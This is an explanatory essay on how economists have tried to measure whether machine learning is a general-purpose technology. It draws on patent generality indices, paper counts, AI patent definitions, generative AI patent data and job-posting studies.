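# Is machine learning a general-purpose technology? How economists have tried to measure it

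## The three criteria and how they are turned into numbers

A general-purpose technology is widely used, keeps improving and enables innovation in the sectors that use it. Steam engines, electricity and computers are the standard examples. Economists single them out for their possible effect on growth. An ordinary invention such as the light bulb raises the growth of output per hour only while people are adopting it. Afterwards, output per hour stays higher but grows no faster than before. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with general-purpose technologies, whose effect on growth lasts longer because they keep improving and keep prompting inventions elsewhere.

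Machine learning is a recent candidate for the label "general-purpose technology". It covers programs that improve at a task by finding patterns in data, including deep learning, generative AI and the large language models behind today's chatbots. To judge whether it qualifies, economists need to define what the label requires and find a way to measure it. They had worked on both problems for years before they turned to machine learning, mostly using electricity and computers as test cases.

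### The definition and the feedback loop

The definition comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper published as a journal article in 1995. Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) gave its three parts short names. Pervasiveness means use across many sectors of the economy. Improvement means the technology keeps getting better or cheaper. Innovation spawning means it leads the sectors that use it to make their own inventions. Bresnahan restated the definition with little change in a 2010 survey, also called *General Purpose Technologies*. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) takes its version from him and refers to innovation in "application sectors", the industries that buy the technology and build on it.

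The definition rests on a model in which a core technology and the sectors that use it spur each other's progress. Semiconductors are the main example. Manufacturers first put transistors into hearing aids, then into radios, television sets and computers. Each of these industries does its own research, and the return depends on the chips it can buy. A better computer design, for example, earns more when it can run on a faster processor. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this "innovational complementarity". Let z be the quality of the core technology, T the technical level of a using sector, and π that sector's earnings before research costs. The condition is ∂²π/∂z∂T > 0, which means that a better core technology increases what the sector gains from a further advance of its own.

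When the chip maker improves its chips, research becomes more profitable in the sectors that use them, so those sectors do more of it, up to the point where another advance would cost as much as it brings in. Their improved products raise demand for chips, especially good ones, which makes another round of research worthwhile for the chip maker. Meanwhile, industries that had found chips too poor or too expensive begin to buy them, and the market grows again.

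In the model, ordinary buying and selling does not drive this loop hard enough. Suppose the two sides deal only at arm's length: one sells, the other buys, and they neither plan together nor sign contracts about future research. The chip maker can recover its research costs only by charging more than a chip costs to produce, but that margin lowers the buyers' return on their own research. A price equal to production cost would give the buyers the right incentive and leave the chip maker nothing to pay for research. If instead the chip maker could charge every buyer the full value of the chips, the buyers would have no reason to innovate. No price gets both sides right, so both do less research than would be best for the economy as a whole, and each side's restraint shrinks the other's market. (The proof assumes that better chips are worth at least as much to the users together as they add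 to the chip maker's profit, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg defend as plausible.)

Users also affect one another. When one industry buys more chips and the chip maker responds with better ones, every other industry gains without paying for it, and no buyer takes that gain into account. Large early customers can therefore matter a great deal. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Defense Department was willing to pay for components well beyond what manufacturers could then make, and civilian industries later benefited.

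This explains why innovation is "too little". It is also "too late", because each side has trouble foreseeing what the other will do. A computer maker can start designing before the next processor arrives only if it knows roughly what the processor will look like. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, adds that the difficulty is worst at the beginning, when the inventor of a core technology would have to anticipate uses nobody has invented yet.

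Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed testing this directly by regressing productivity growth on research spending in the core sector, research spending in the using sectors, and the product of the two. A positive coefficient on the product would indicate the feedback loop. The coefficient should be large early in a technology's life and shrink later. They did not run the regression, which would require a list of all or most of the using sectors and data on their research budgets. The studies below use more accessible data, such as prices, capital stocks and patents, which do not measure the loop directly.

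### Methods of invention

A method of invention is a tool or technique that makes research more productive. The idea goes back to the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing. Breeders had gained a procedure for producing superior corn for each locality, which mattered because no single hybrid suited every farm.

Baily and colleagues use the compound microscope as an example of a method of invention and the electric dynamo as an example of a general-purpose technology. Factory owners use electric current to run machines, which leads engineers to invent new machines designed around it. A microscope helps biologists make discoveries that eventually lead to a new drug, but it isn't part of the drug itself.

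One technology can be both. Offices use computers to run payrolls, and researchers use them to simulate experiments and look for new drugs. Jovanovic and Rousseau treat innovation spawning as, in a sense, a version of pervasiveness, since a technology that spreads everywhere should also spread to researchers. Baily and Kane (2026) see suggestive evidence that generative AI belongs in both categories. The distinction still matters for measurement, because a tool used only in laboratories would not be pervasive, however much it helped science, and proof that scientists have adopted a tool is little evidence that banks or farms have.

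### Measuring spread

Pervasiveness is the easiest of the three criteria to measure. Researchers collect items connected with a technology, such as patents or job advertisements, sort them by field or industry, and calculate how evenly they are spread. Two formulas are common, and economists have applied both to machine learning.

The generality index works on patent citations. A patent has to cite the earlier patents on which it builds, so an invention with citations from many fields has probably been useful in many fields. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, define the index as 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the citations that fall in each technology class:

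G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Suppose ten patents cite an invention, and they are split 4, 3, 2 and 1 among four classes. The squared shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so the index is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If all ten patents are in one class, the only share is 1 and the index is 0.

The Gini coefficient, more familiar as a measure of income inequality, is the sum of the differences between all pairs of classes, divided by the number of classes times the number of items. For four classes with 4, 3, 2 and 1 items, the six differences add up to 10, so the coefficient is 10 divided by 40, or 0.25. If all ten items are in one class, three of the differences are 10 and the other three are 0, so the coefficient is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75.

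| Spread over four classes | Generality index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| All items in one class | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Equal shares | 0.75 | 0 |

The two scales run in opposite directions. A technology that has spread widely has a high generality index and a low Gini coefficient.

Both numbers also depend on how the classes are defined. Adding four empty classes to the example leaves the generality index at 0.70 but raises the Gini coefficient from 0.25 to 0.625. Splitting the largest class into two equal halves raises the generality index to 0.78, although nothing about the invention has changed. Small citation counts are also a problem, because an invention with three citations cannot reach more than three classes. Hall and Trajtenberg correct for this by multiplying the index by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations, which raises the index by a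 ninth for an invention with ten citations.

### Trying the yardsticks on electricity and computers

A useful measure should at least work for the technologies that everyone already accepts as general-purpose. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared electricity with information technology in the United States on all three criteria. They start each era in the year when the technology reached one percent of the median sector's horsepower or capital, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology.

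Electricity did better on pervasiveness. Manufacturing sectors adopted it at about the same time, whereas computers and software had passed 5 percent of the capital stock in six sectors by 1975 but made little headway in some others until after 1985. Information technology did far better on improvement. Relative to consumer prices, electricity became cheaper by a factor of 10 and computers by a factor of 10,000. Information technology also did better on innovation spawning, which Jovanovic and Rousseau measured using patents and trademarks per person. Both rose during the two eras, but much more steeply in the information technology era.

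So each technology does better than the other on at least one measure, and Jovanovic and Rousseau count both as general-purpose technologies. But the test is fairly easy to pass. The electricity figures cover horsepower in 15 manufacturing sectors, while the information technology figures cover capital in 62 sectors of the wider economy. The price of a kilowatt-hour doesn't reflect improvements in electric motors. A nationwide rise in patenting could have many causes, including changes in patent law, although Jovanovic and Rousseau point out that trademarks, which patent law does not govern, also rose. The price of motor vehicles fell about as much as the price of electricity, so the car might also qualify on price alone.

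In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tested whether electricity met the criteria for a general-purpose technology. They examined which patents from 1976 to 2002 cited US patents from the 1920s in four groups (electricity, chemicals, mechanical and other). The electricity patents were more original than the others, in that they cited fewer earlier patents, but they had lower generality scores, fewer later citations and a shorter period of influence. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not qualify and that chemicals met the criteria at least as well.

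Kander, Enflo and Schön (2007), in *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology*, reply that citations are the wrong measure, because a technology that is general enough becomes common knowledge, and nobody who patents a new lamp or machine tool cites the electricity patents of the 1880s. In their own study of Swedish industry, they traced electricity use and energy productivity over several decades and found that electrification had raised productivity in machinery and chemicals. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, add that the patent sample left out computers and communications, two of the largest uses of electricity. They think patents can give a minimum estimate of a technology's reach but can never rule it out as a general-purpose technology.

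The criticism of the conclusion about electricity is convincing, but accepting it makes patent data less useful. If a low score never counts against a technology, researchers can use patent data only to confirm what they already suspect, and a high score is weaker evidence.

High scores can also mislead. Hall and Trajtenberg examined the 780 most cited of nearly three million US patents granted between 1967 and 1999. Chemical patents tended to rank highest on the generality index, partly because the US patent office divides what is really one large field into many classes. When the patents were ranked by how fast the fields citing them were growing, nearly all the top ones were in computing and communications. Patents with long delays before citation were mostly in older, slower-moving fields such as packaging, though one might also expect long delays for a technology that takes decades to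 spread. Hall and Trajtenberg warn that the measures "clearly give contradictory messages when taken separately".

Hall and Trajtenberg then kept only the patents that ranked in the top fifth on all three measures: generality, the generality of the citing patents, and growth of the patent's class. Eighteen of the twenty that remained concerned information and communication technology, many of them object-oriented software or internet commerce. They call this a qualified success. The result is encouraging, but they had no established rule for combining the measures, and they judged the result by whether it matched the technologies most people would already have named.

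### No agreed threshold

Even perfect measures would not settle how high a technology must score to count as general-purpose. Jovanovic and Rousseau observe that most technologies meet each criterion to some degree, so general-purpose technologies differ from the rest only in degree. Nobody has set a minimum generality index or rate of price decline for the label. Some scholars accept only two or three cases since the industrial revolution, while Bekar and colleagues accept many more, including lasers and the three-masted sailing ship. A single technology's score therefore means little unless we compare it with other technologies' scores, measured in the same way.

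The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that general-purpose technology is a useful category. He raised the question in 2008 and again in a 2011 book, where he points out that the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably large effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and hardly matters. He also asks whether the histories of steam, electricity and computing are similar enough to be grouped together. Bekar and colleagues reply that economists also classify firms as monopolies and oligopolies, and find those classes useful despite borderline cases. They exclude the felt-tipped pen because it has close substitutes. This answers the pen example, but the absence of close substitutes is a requirement they have added to the original three, and neither the generality index nor the Gini coefficient measures it.

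## Evidence from papers and patents that machine learning is a method of invention

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (a 2018 working paper that became a book chapter in 2019), Cockburn, Henderson and Stern looked in scientific papers and US patents for signs that machine learning makes research more productive. They argue that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, may be both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention.

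### Why they set deep learning apart

Much research consists of trying many candidates to find the few that work, and each trial takes skilled labor. The start-up Atomwise trained neural networks to predict how candidate drug molecules would behave, so that chemists could test the most promising ones first. Cockburn and colleagues also expect machine learning to let researchers work on problems they previously had no way to approach, and this effect may matter more. They compare machine learning to lenses, which were useful in spectacles and also opened up new fields of research when used in microscopes and telescopes.

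Few research tools reach that far. Genetically engineered mice changed biomedical research, for example, but they are no help in designing aircraft. Cockburn and colleagues therefore treat the two labels as separate questions, with an example for each combination of answers:

| | Not a general-purpose technology | Possible general-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as autonomous vehicles |
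| **Method of invention** | Fixed algorithms, such as those for reading brain scans | Deep learning |

Cockburn and colleagues divide AI into three fields. Symbolic systems represent knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. They did well in early demonstrations such as board games, but the economists think work on them has stalled. Robots mostly make goods in factories and contribute little to research, although space probes are an exception. Learning systems adjust themselves until their outputs fit the data, and researchers can train similar networks on molecules, images or prices. If only learning systems are a method of invention, a count of all AI research could easily obscure that.

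### What the papers and patents show

Cockburn and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for about 40 terms. They found 98,124 publications up to 2015 and classified 95,840 of them. About 61 percent were on learning, 22 percent on robotics and 12 percent on symbolic systems, and the rest were on AI in general. For patents, they combined the US patent office's classes for artificial intelligence and robots with a search of patent titles, and found 13,615 patents granted between 1990 and 2014. About 40 percent were in robotics, and learning and symbolic systems each had a little under 30 percent.

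Cockburn and colleagues also used the search terms to assign each paper to a field. "Neural networks" put a paper under learning, "computer vision" under robotics, and "natural language processing" under symbolic systems. Some of these choices look odd now, because deep learning had its first famous success in computer vision, in the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest, and language processing now relies on neural networks. The robotics and symbolic counts probably include some learning papers. The learning count may also be too high, because one of its terms is "decision-making", and doctors and economists often write about decisions without using machine learning. Cockburn and colleagues tried other versions of the list and found much the same set of papers, but this does little to show whether they sorted the papers into the right fields.

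Their main finding is that the number of AI papers in computer science journals stagnated, while the number in other journals rose quickly after 2009. Learning papers outside computer science more than doubled in seven years and came to make up just under half of all AI papers. The rise began around the time neural networks started to perform surprisingly well.

| Field | Learning papers, 2004–2006 | Learning papers, 2013–2015 | Growth | Growth of robotics papers |
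|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 271 | 970 | 258% | 348% |
| Biology | 258 | 600 | 133% | 97% |
| Medicine | 231 | 516 | 123% | 20% |
| Economics | 292 | 423 | 45% | 20% |
| Physics | 343 | 388 | 13% | 135% |
| Mathematics | 417 | 414 | −1% | 78% |
| Computer science | 3,889 | 4,582 | 18% | −8% |

The contrast with robotics is not clear enough to support the argument. Across the eleven fields outside computer science that Cockburn and colleagues list, learning papers grew by 75 percent and robotics papers by 25 percent. But most of the early robotics papers were in telecommunications, probably because "sensor networks" was counted as a robotics term, and their number fell sharply. Without telecommunications, robotics papers grew by 144 percent, from 353 to 861, and learning papers by 79 percent, from 2,612 to 4,688. Learning clearly had the larger presence in other sciences, but it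 grew faster than robotics only if telecommunications is included.

The shift is smaller in the patents. Robotics kept its lead through 2014, and growth in learning patents sped up only in the last few years of the data. About 77 percent of the patents were in computing, compared with 44 percent of the papers. Patent offices take years to examine an application, which may explain part of the difference.

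These counts are reasonable evidence of pervasiveness, at least within science. Cockburn and colleagues also take the field's rapid growth as a sign of improvement, though researchers can keep publishing more about a tool after it has stopped improving. They did not trace innovation spawning and thought it was probably far too early to try.

The counts are even weaker evidence on whether machine learning is a method of invention. A biologist who replaces an older statistical technique with a neural network adds a paper to the total, whether or not the change helps her discover more. Showing that research has become more productive would require comparing results per hour or per dollar with and without the tool, and neither database contains that information. In a comment printed with the chapter, the economist Matthew Mitchell adds that machine learning finds what works and exploits it, so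 it could be a technology for imitation as much as for innovation.

### Four definitions of an AI patent

Another problem is that researchers disagree about which patents concern AI. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, applied four definitions to US patents granted from 1990 to 2019:

- **Keywords:** the patent contains one of Cockburn and colleagues' search terms, anywhere in its text.
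- **Science:** the patent cites at least one scientific paper on AI.
- **WIPO:** the patent meets a combination of keywords and technology codes drawn up by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency.
- **US patent office:** a machine learning program trained by the office labels the patent as AI.

The four sets range from about 54,000 to 595,000 patents and contain about 732,000 in total. Only 10,062 patents, or 1.37 percent of the total, meet all four definitions. The share could not have exceeded about 7 percent, because the smallest set is only that large. Still, more than four-fifths of the keyword patents fail at least one of the other definitions. Under the broadest definition, one in six US patents granted in 2019 was an AI patent.

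Hötte and colleagues then tested whether each set looks like a general-purpose technology. Two of their measures concern pervasiveness. One is the generality index, which is higher when citations come from a wider spread of technology classes. The other is the average number of classes whose patents cite a given patent. Both exclude citations from a patent's own class.

| Patents | Number | Generality index, broadest classes | Average number of citing classes |
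|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 0.81 | 2.98 |
| Science | 178,004 | 0.77 | 2.53 |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 0.76 | 2.57 |
| US patent office | 595,047 | 0.73 | 2.38 |
| All US patents | | 0.83 | 2.14 |
| Computing | | 0.70 | 2.17 |

All four AI sets score lower than patents as a whole on the index, but higher on the number of citing classes. They score lower on the index because Hötte and colleagues calculate it for a whole set at once, by pooling the set's citations. The set of all patents includes dyes, tractors and telephones, so its citations come from every class, even if each invention is cited only in related fields. A single technology can hardly score higher, and Hötte and colleagues call the result "a natural feature" of the index.

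The number of citing classes is averaged over individual patents, which avoids the pooling problem. But it tends to be higher for patents with many citations, because each citation is another chance to reach a new class. When Hötte and colleagues looked only at patents with at least one citation, the largest AI set's lead almost vanished (2.83 classes, compared with 2.81 for all patents). The keyword set kept a clear lead, at 3.44.

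Computing is a more useful comparison because it is a single field and a standard example of a general-purpose technology. All four AI sets score higher than computing on both measures. But computing scores well below patents as a whole on the index and about the same on citing classes. If a standard example does no better than the average patent, the measures cannot establish whether a doubtful case is a general-purpose technology.

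The other results are also mixed. The number of AI patents grew by an average of 12 to 15 percent a year, compared with 5 percent for all patents and 13 percent for computing patents. Hötte and colleagues also counted how many classes the patent office assigns to each patent, as a sign that AI is being combined with other technologies. At the broadest level of classification, AI patents averaged between 1.27 and 1.43 classes, depending on the definition of AI, compared with 1.36 for all patents. Their closest proxy for innovation spawning is the number of non-AI patents that cite AI patents, which rose under every definition.

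The keyword set's high score also needs caution, because some of its breadth may come from robotics, the field that Cockburn and colleagues considered an unlikely method of invention. The set includes robots because they wrote the keywords to cover all three of their fields. About 31 percent of its patents have a code for industrial operations and transport, compared with 4 to 11 percent in the other sets, and the robot maker Fanuc is one of the largest owners of these patents.

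Hötte and colleagues conclude that all four definitions are consistent with AI being a general-purpose technology. The same figures are also consistent with AI being a fast-growing branch of computing that has a somewhat wider reach than the rest. The measured size of AI varies by a factor of eleven depending on the definition, and AI looks more general than the average patent on some measures and less general on others.

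### Patents and research since generative AI

Those data end in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. A WIPO report from July 2026 gives more recent figures for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (Brachmann, 2026) reports that more new patent families appeared in 2024 and 2025 than in the preceding decade. A patent family groups the filings for one invention in different countries. *世界知识产权组织：中国生成式人工智能专利数量全球领跑* (People's Daily, 2026) puts the total for the two years at 56,000, nearly 77 percent of it from inventors in China.

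The largest applicants now include the insurer Ping An and the electricity company State Grid, alongside technology companies such as SoftBank and Tencent. WIPO's director general, Daren Tang, also mentioned large firms in finance, telecommunications and infrastructure. This supports the claim that the technology is pervasive, since these firms are developing it for their own industries. But we can't tell from a list of the largest applicants how evenly the patents are spread. A study of US patents can also miss much of this activity, since applicants from China account for only 1 or 2 percent of each of Hötte and colleagues' sets.

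Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), suggest four ways generative AI could help people invent. It can fill gaps in imperfect observations, such as a blurred image of a galaxy, and analyze large collections of text. It can simulate equipment or patients, so some research needs fewer facilities. It can also draft grant applications and literature reviews, although Baily and colleagues leave open whether this saves time after someone checks the drafts.

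They offer three indicators that this is happening, and each has a weakness:

- **AI patents:** The US patent office's count of AI patents began to climb in 2018 and has stayed about 50 percent above its earlier level since 2019. Patents in areas close to generative AI, such as language and speech, rose further. But most of the overall rise came before ChatGPT, and these are patents on AI, which need not be inventions made with its help.
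- **Use by researchers:** Conversations with Anthropic's Claude involve scientific tasks far more often than the number of scientists would suggest. This shows that people use the model for research tasks, though it does not show what they discover.
- **Company calls:** Since 2023, about 60 public companies per quarter have mentioned AI within ten words of terms such as "research" or "discover" in their conference calls. That is a small number, and a company that talks about its research on AI would count as well as one that uses AI for research.

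Baily and colleagues are inconsistent about the strength of the evidence. In their abstract, they report "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention, but in their conclusion they find strong evidence that it has the potential to be both. The second claim is easier to defend, because generative AI could have that potential without any measured increase in discoveries.

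They also list reasons for caution. Firms may fail to reorganize around the technology, or may build more data centers than they need. The benefits could take decades, as they did with the transistor. Generative AI may only replace the fading contribution of earlier machine learning, leaving productivity growth unchanged. They also ask whether the models can learn the underlying structure of a problem or only collect useful rules of thumb, since a system that hasn't learned that structure could not formulate new scientific laws.

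### From proofs to experiments

Generative AI has advanced quickly in mathematics. Baily and colleagues cite competition-level problems as an example of work people once considered distinctively human that AI can now do.

It is less clear how much of this success will carry over to laboratory science. A computer can check a proof quickly, so a model can make many attempts and discard the failures. A biologist with a new hypothesis may have to grow cells or treat animals for months, and the result can still be ambiguous.

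When Cockburn and colleagues wrote their chapter, firms such as Atomwise could already use neural networks to rank candidate molecules, but no new drug found this way had reached the market. A highly ranked molecule still has to pass laboratory tests and clinical trials.

Slow testing can limit the gains from AI. Suppose a project takes ten months, four for ideas and analysis and six for experiments. If AI makes the first part four times as fast, the project takes seven months, so the researchers finish about 1.4 times as many projects in a year. Even if the first part took no time, they would finish only about 1.7 times as many. Larger gains would require faster experiments, or predictions good enough to replace some of them. Baily and colleagues note that materials scientists already use machine learning to predict the properties of new metal alloys, which saves them some of the physical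 tests.

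## Comparing machine learning with other technologies in job postings

Employers usually need people who understand a new technology before they can do much with it, so job advertisements may show its spread earlier than patents do. In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (2022; published in *Research Policy* in 2023), Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis used job advertisements to compare machine learning with other emerging technologies in the United States.

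Goldfarb and colleagues chose job postings over patents because patents record invention but not adoption. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program, for example, does not appear in patent data. Patent examination also takes about three years on average, and citations need about a decade to become informative. By then it is too late for managers, their intended readers, to act on the answer. Many technologies also have no patent class of their own, which is one reason researchers disagree about what counts as an AI patent.

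### How they sorted the postings

The data came from Burning Glass Technologies, now called Lightcast, where Taska worked. The company collects advertisements from more than 40,000 online job boards. Goldfarb and colleagues used 202 million US postings from January 2010 to October 2019, which somewhat overrepresent skilled jobs. Burning Glass had already extracted 17,422 different skills from the postings and grouped them into 644 clusters.

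They chose the technologies from the "hype cycle" lists of emerging technologies published by the consulting firm Gartner. They took every technology on the lists from 1995 to 2019 that was also a skill in the job data, which gave them 21. They left out mobile phones, tablets and drones, which were too broad to match a skill. As an alternative, they looked at technologies featured on the covers of *Science* and *Nature*, and found mostly the same ones, plus fracking.

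A posting counts toward machine learning if it lists at least one skill from the machine learning cluster, and it can count toward several technologies at once. It counts as research if it lists a skill from the research methodology, laboratory research, medical research or clinical research cluster. About 2 percent of all postings meet this definition. Goldfarb and colleagues did not use job titles to identify research jobs because titles such as "market research analyst" would have led them to include the wrong jobs.

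Both rules are loose. One of their examples of a machine learning posting is a Salesforce advertisement for a product manager. One of their examples of a research posting is an advertisement for a vice president at the finance company Synchrony. The skills it lists include focus groups and market research, which they wanted to exclude. They argue that missing some research jobs does no harm if it affects all technologies alike. The same would have to be true of jobs included by mistake.

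### Four measures for three criteria

Goldfarb and colleagues measured pervasiveness by calculating the Gini coefficient of a technology's postings across industries, where a low value means an even spread. They measured improvement by the number of research postings and the share of the technology's postings that are for research, reasoning that a technology keeps improving only if people keep working on it. They measured innovation spawning by calculating the Gini coefficient for the research postings alone. If insurers, retailers and hospitals all look for researchers who know machine learning, they are probably trying to invent something with it.

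Five technologies that overlap heavily with machine learning were compared separately, leaving 16. The table gives the 2019 values for six of those 16, with ranks in brackets.

| Technology | Gini, all postings | Research postings | Research share | Gini, research postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.65 (5th) | 19,772 (1st) | 13.0% (4th) | 0.60 (1st) |
| Cloud computing | 0.62 (3rd) | 11,274 (2nd) | 1.9% (13th) | 0.63 (2nd) |
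| Robotics | 0.57 (2nd) | 6,405 (3rd) | 6.1% (7th) | 0.64 (3rd) |
| Telecommunications | 0.55 (1st) | 6,354 (4th) | 1.6% (14th) | 0.74 (5th) |
| Blockchain | 0.77 (9th) | 524 (11th) | 3.3% (11th) | 0.89 (9th) |
| CRISPR (gene editing) | 0.95 (15th) | 2,609 (5th) | 71.1% (1st) | 0.90 (11th) |

Machine learning was the only technology to rank in the top five on every measure. Telecommunications jobs were the most evenly spread across industries, but telecommunications research was concentrated in fewer of them. CRISPR is mostly a research tool, and few industries use it. Blockchain scored low on every measure. Some researchers had called it general-purpose, but Goldfarb and colleagues consider that unlikely in its current form. So the method can at least provide evidence that a technology is not general-purpose. Those who defended electricity's status as a general-purpose technology said patents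 could never provide such evidence.

The figures for individual industries are perhaps the best evidence of innovation spawning. In 2010, finance and insurance firms posted 117 research jobs that called for machine learning. In 2019 they posted 2,682, more than the information sector's 1,688. Manufacturers' postings for such jobs rose from 123 to 2,045 over the same period. About a quarter of the machine learning research postings from 2019 are missing from this breakdown, presumably because many advertisements don't identify the employer.

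Robotics deserves more attention in this debate. It ranks in the top three on three of the four measures, even though Cockburn and colleagues used industrial robots as their example of a technology that is neither general-purpose nor a method of invention.

### Why the candidate is a cluster

The five technologies in the separate comparison are business intelligence (software for company reports and dashboards), big data, data mining, data science and natural language processing. Employers often list them together with machine learning. In 2019, 54 percent of natural language processing postings and 36 percent of data science postings also mentioned machine learning, compared with 9 percent of robotics postings. Because ranking these technologies against one another would partly mean comparing the same jobs, Goldfarb and colleagues used machine learning to represent the group. They chose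 it because it was the technology economists most often proposed as general-purpose.

| Technology | Gini, all postings | Research postings | Research share | Gini, research postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business intelligence | 0.42 | 10,921 | 3.2% | 0.56 |
| Data mining | 0.49 | 13,499 | 14.3% | 0.51 |
| Data science | 0.56 | 26,527 | 14.1% | 0.55 |
| Big data | 0.63 | 12,540 | 4.8% | 0.64 |
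| Machine learning | 0.65 | 19,772 | 13.0% | 0.60 |
| Natural language processing | 0.67 | 4,250 | 10.8% | 0.73 |

Machine learning does not lead this group on any measure. In a single list of all 21 technologies, it would rank ninth for the spread of its postings, second for the number of research postings, sixth for the research share and fourth for the spread of research postings. Data science would rank above it on all four. This is why Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the whole cluster, rather than machine learning alone, is "relatively likely" to be a general-purpose technology.

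The conclusion is sensible, since a company that wants predictions from its data also needs people to collect and clean the data. But it is unclear exactly which technologies belong in the cluster. Only 4 percent of business intelligence postings mentioned machine learning in 2019, and many business intelligence jobs probably involved only sales reports. Business intelligence also has the most even spread of the six technologies, so including it makes the cluster look more pervasive. Goldfarb and colleagues report the six separately and do not calculate a score for the cluster.

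Natural language processing, the field that later produced ChatGPT, had the weakest results of the six technologies and was the only one in which the researchers did not see features of a general-purpose technology.

### Checking the measures against patents

Goldfarb and colleagues tested whether the postings measure anything relevant by comparing them with a patent method that does not depend on later citations. *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data* (Petralia, 2020) used this method to score technologies on the growth of patenting, the variety of patents that use their vocabulary, and how often patents combine them with other technologies.

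They could not copy this exactly, because Petralia started from patent classes and most of their technologies don't have one. Instead, they searched Google Patents for the skill names from the job data. For each technology and year, they counted the patents granted and the number of patent classes to which those patents belonged. This gave them two patent measures instead of three, for 20 technologies over ten years. (They left out polymer science because its only search term was too generic.)

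Three of the four posting measures correlate with the patent measures as expected. Among technologies in the same year, a Gini coefficient lower by 0.1 is associated with about 44 percent more patents and 16 percent more patent classes. Technologies with more research postings, or a more even spread of them, also tend to have more patents and more patent classes.

By contrast, a research share ten percentage points higher is associated with about 41 percent fewer patents. Goldfarb and colleagues had not predicted the direction of this relationship, and the result makes sense because the highest shares belong to specialized laboratory fields such as CRISPR and nanotechnology. But their ranking counts a high share in a technology's favor, and machine learning's lead depends on this. If we average only the other three ranks, machine learning and cloud computing tie at 2.3, followed by robotics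 at 2.7.

Goldfarb and colleagues also tested whether postings predict patents five years later, beyond what the earlier patents predict. All four measures help predict the number of patents, though the relationship for the research share is again in the opposite direction from the other three. Only the spread of research postings predicts the range of patent classes, and the effect is small. A Gini coefficient lower by 0.1 is associated with about 2 percent more classes, and this effect disappears when the gap is six years.

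So postings contain early information about patenting, but this doesn't establish that either postings or patents identify general-purpose technologies. Some of the agreement between them may also reflect how many jobs each technology has. A technology with many jobs is likely to have many patents, and one with few jobs can hardly be spread evenly across industries. The five technologies with the fewest postings in 2019 all had Gini coefficients of 0.83 or more. None of the regressions controls for the total number of postings.

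### Objections and replies

Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that they can only rank technologies. There is no agreed threshold for a general-purpose technology, so coming first among 16 could mean that machine learning is one, or only that the other candidates, which include Web 2.0 and radio-frequency tags, were weak. The closest reference point is telecommunications, which other studies have classified as general-purpose. Machine learning in 2019 scores higher than telecommunications on every measure except the spread of all postings, but they warn against reading much into this because telecommunications was already a mature technology. They also suggest treating the ranking as a scale of how strongly technologies enable other innovation, which would be useful to managers even without a cutoff.

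The result also depends on the year measured. In 2010, machine learning's Gini coefficient was 0.78, and Goldfarb and colleagues say it would not have looked pervasive enough to be a general-purpose technology. They say 2010 was too early, since the commercial promise of deep learning became clear only in 2012, so they do not rule out quantum computing, which scored 0.95 in 2019. This is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that the method gives early warning. The ranks for 2010 are more encouraging than the values, since machine learning was seventh of 14 for the spread of all postings but already third on each of the three research measures.

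A more serious problem is that researchers can use a tool without improving it, as biologists do with microscopes. Goldfarb and colleagues' example of a machine learning research job is a cancer bioinformatics position at the drug company AstraZeneca. Whoever got that job probably used machine learning to study tumors without improving the algorithms. Such postings are better evidence that machine learning is a method of invention than that it keeps improving.

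Goldfarb and colleagues reply that research postings are a necessary but not sufficient condition. In their view, many such postings don't prove that a technology is improving, but a low number and a low share suggest that it isn't. They don't apply this condition strictly. They decline to reject cloud computing and telecommunications, which have many research postings but low shares, because there is no theory for choosing between the two measures. Data on prices or performance would test improvement more directly, as they did for electricity and computers.

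Finally, a job posting doesn't show that an employer hired anyone or used the technology. An employer may fail to fill the job, or may list a fashionable skill to signal its intentions. The latter probably happened with quantum computing. In 2019, 74 percent of postings that mentioned it also mentioned the internet of things (everyday devices connected to the internet), and one of the examples is an IBM advertisement for a security consultant. Employers were probably reusing a standard paragraph. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which uses more recent data, similarly notes that postings capture what employers state they want, but not the work people do inside firms or what happens to existing staff. Goldfarb and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend combining postings with other sources, such as venture capital investments and news articles.

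### Job postings since 2019

Nobody seems to have repeated the four measures on data from after 2019. *Recent Trends in the Demand for AI Skills* (Mohnen and Lee, 2024) is the closest study, and it uses the same company's data up to August 2024. The share of US postings that list an AI skill rose from 0.16 percent in 2010 to 0.84 percent in 2019 and 1.62 percent in the first eight months of 2024. By then, AI skills appeared in at least 1 percent of postings in 29 percent of industries and nearly a quarter of occupations, including some far from computing, such as proofreading.

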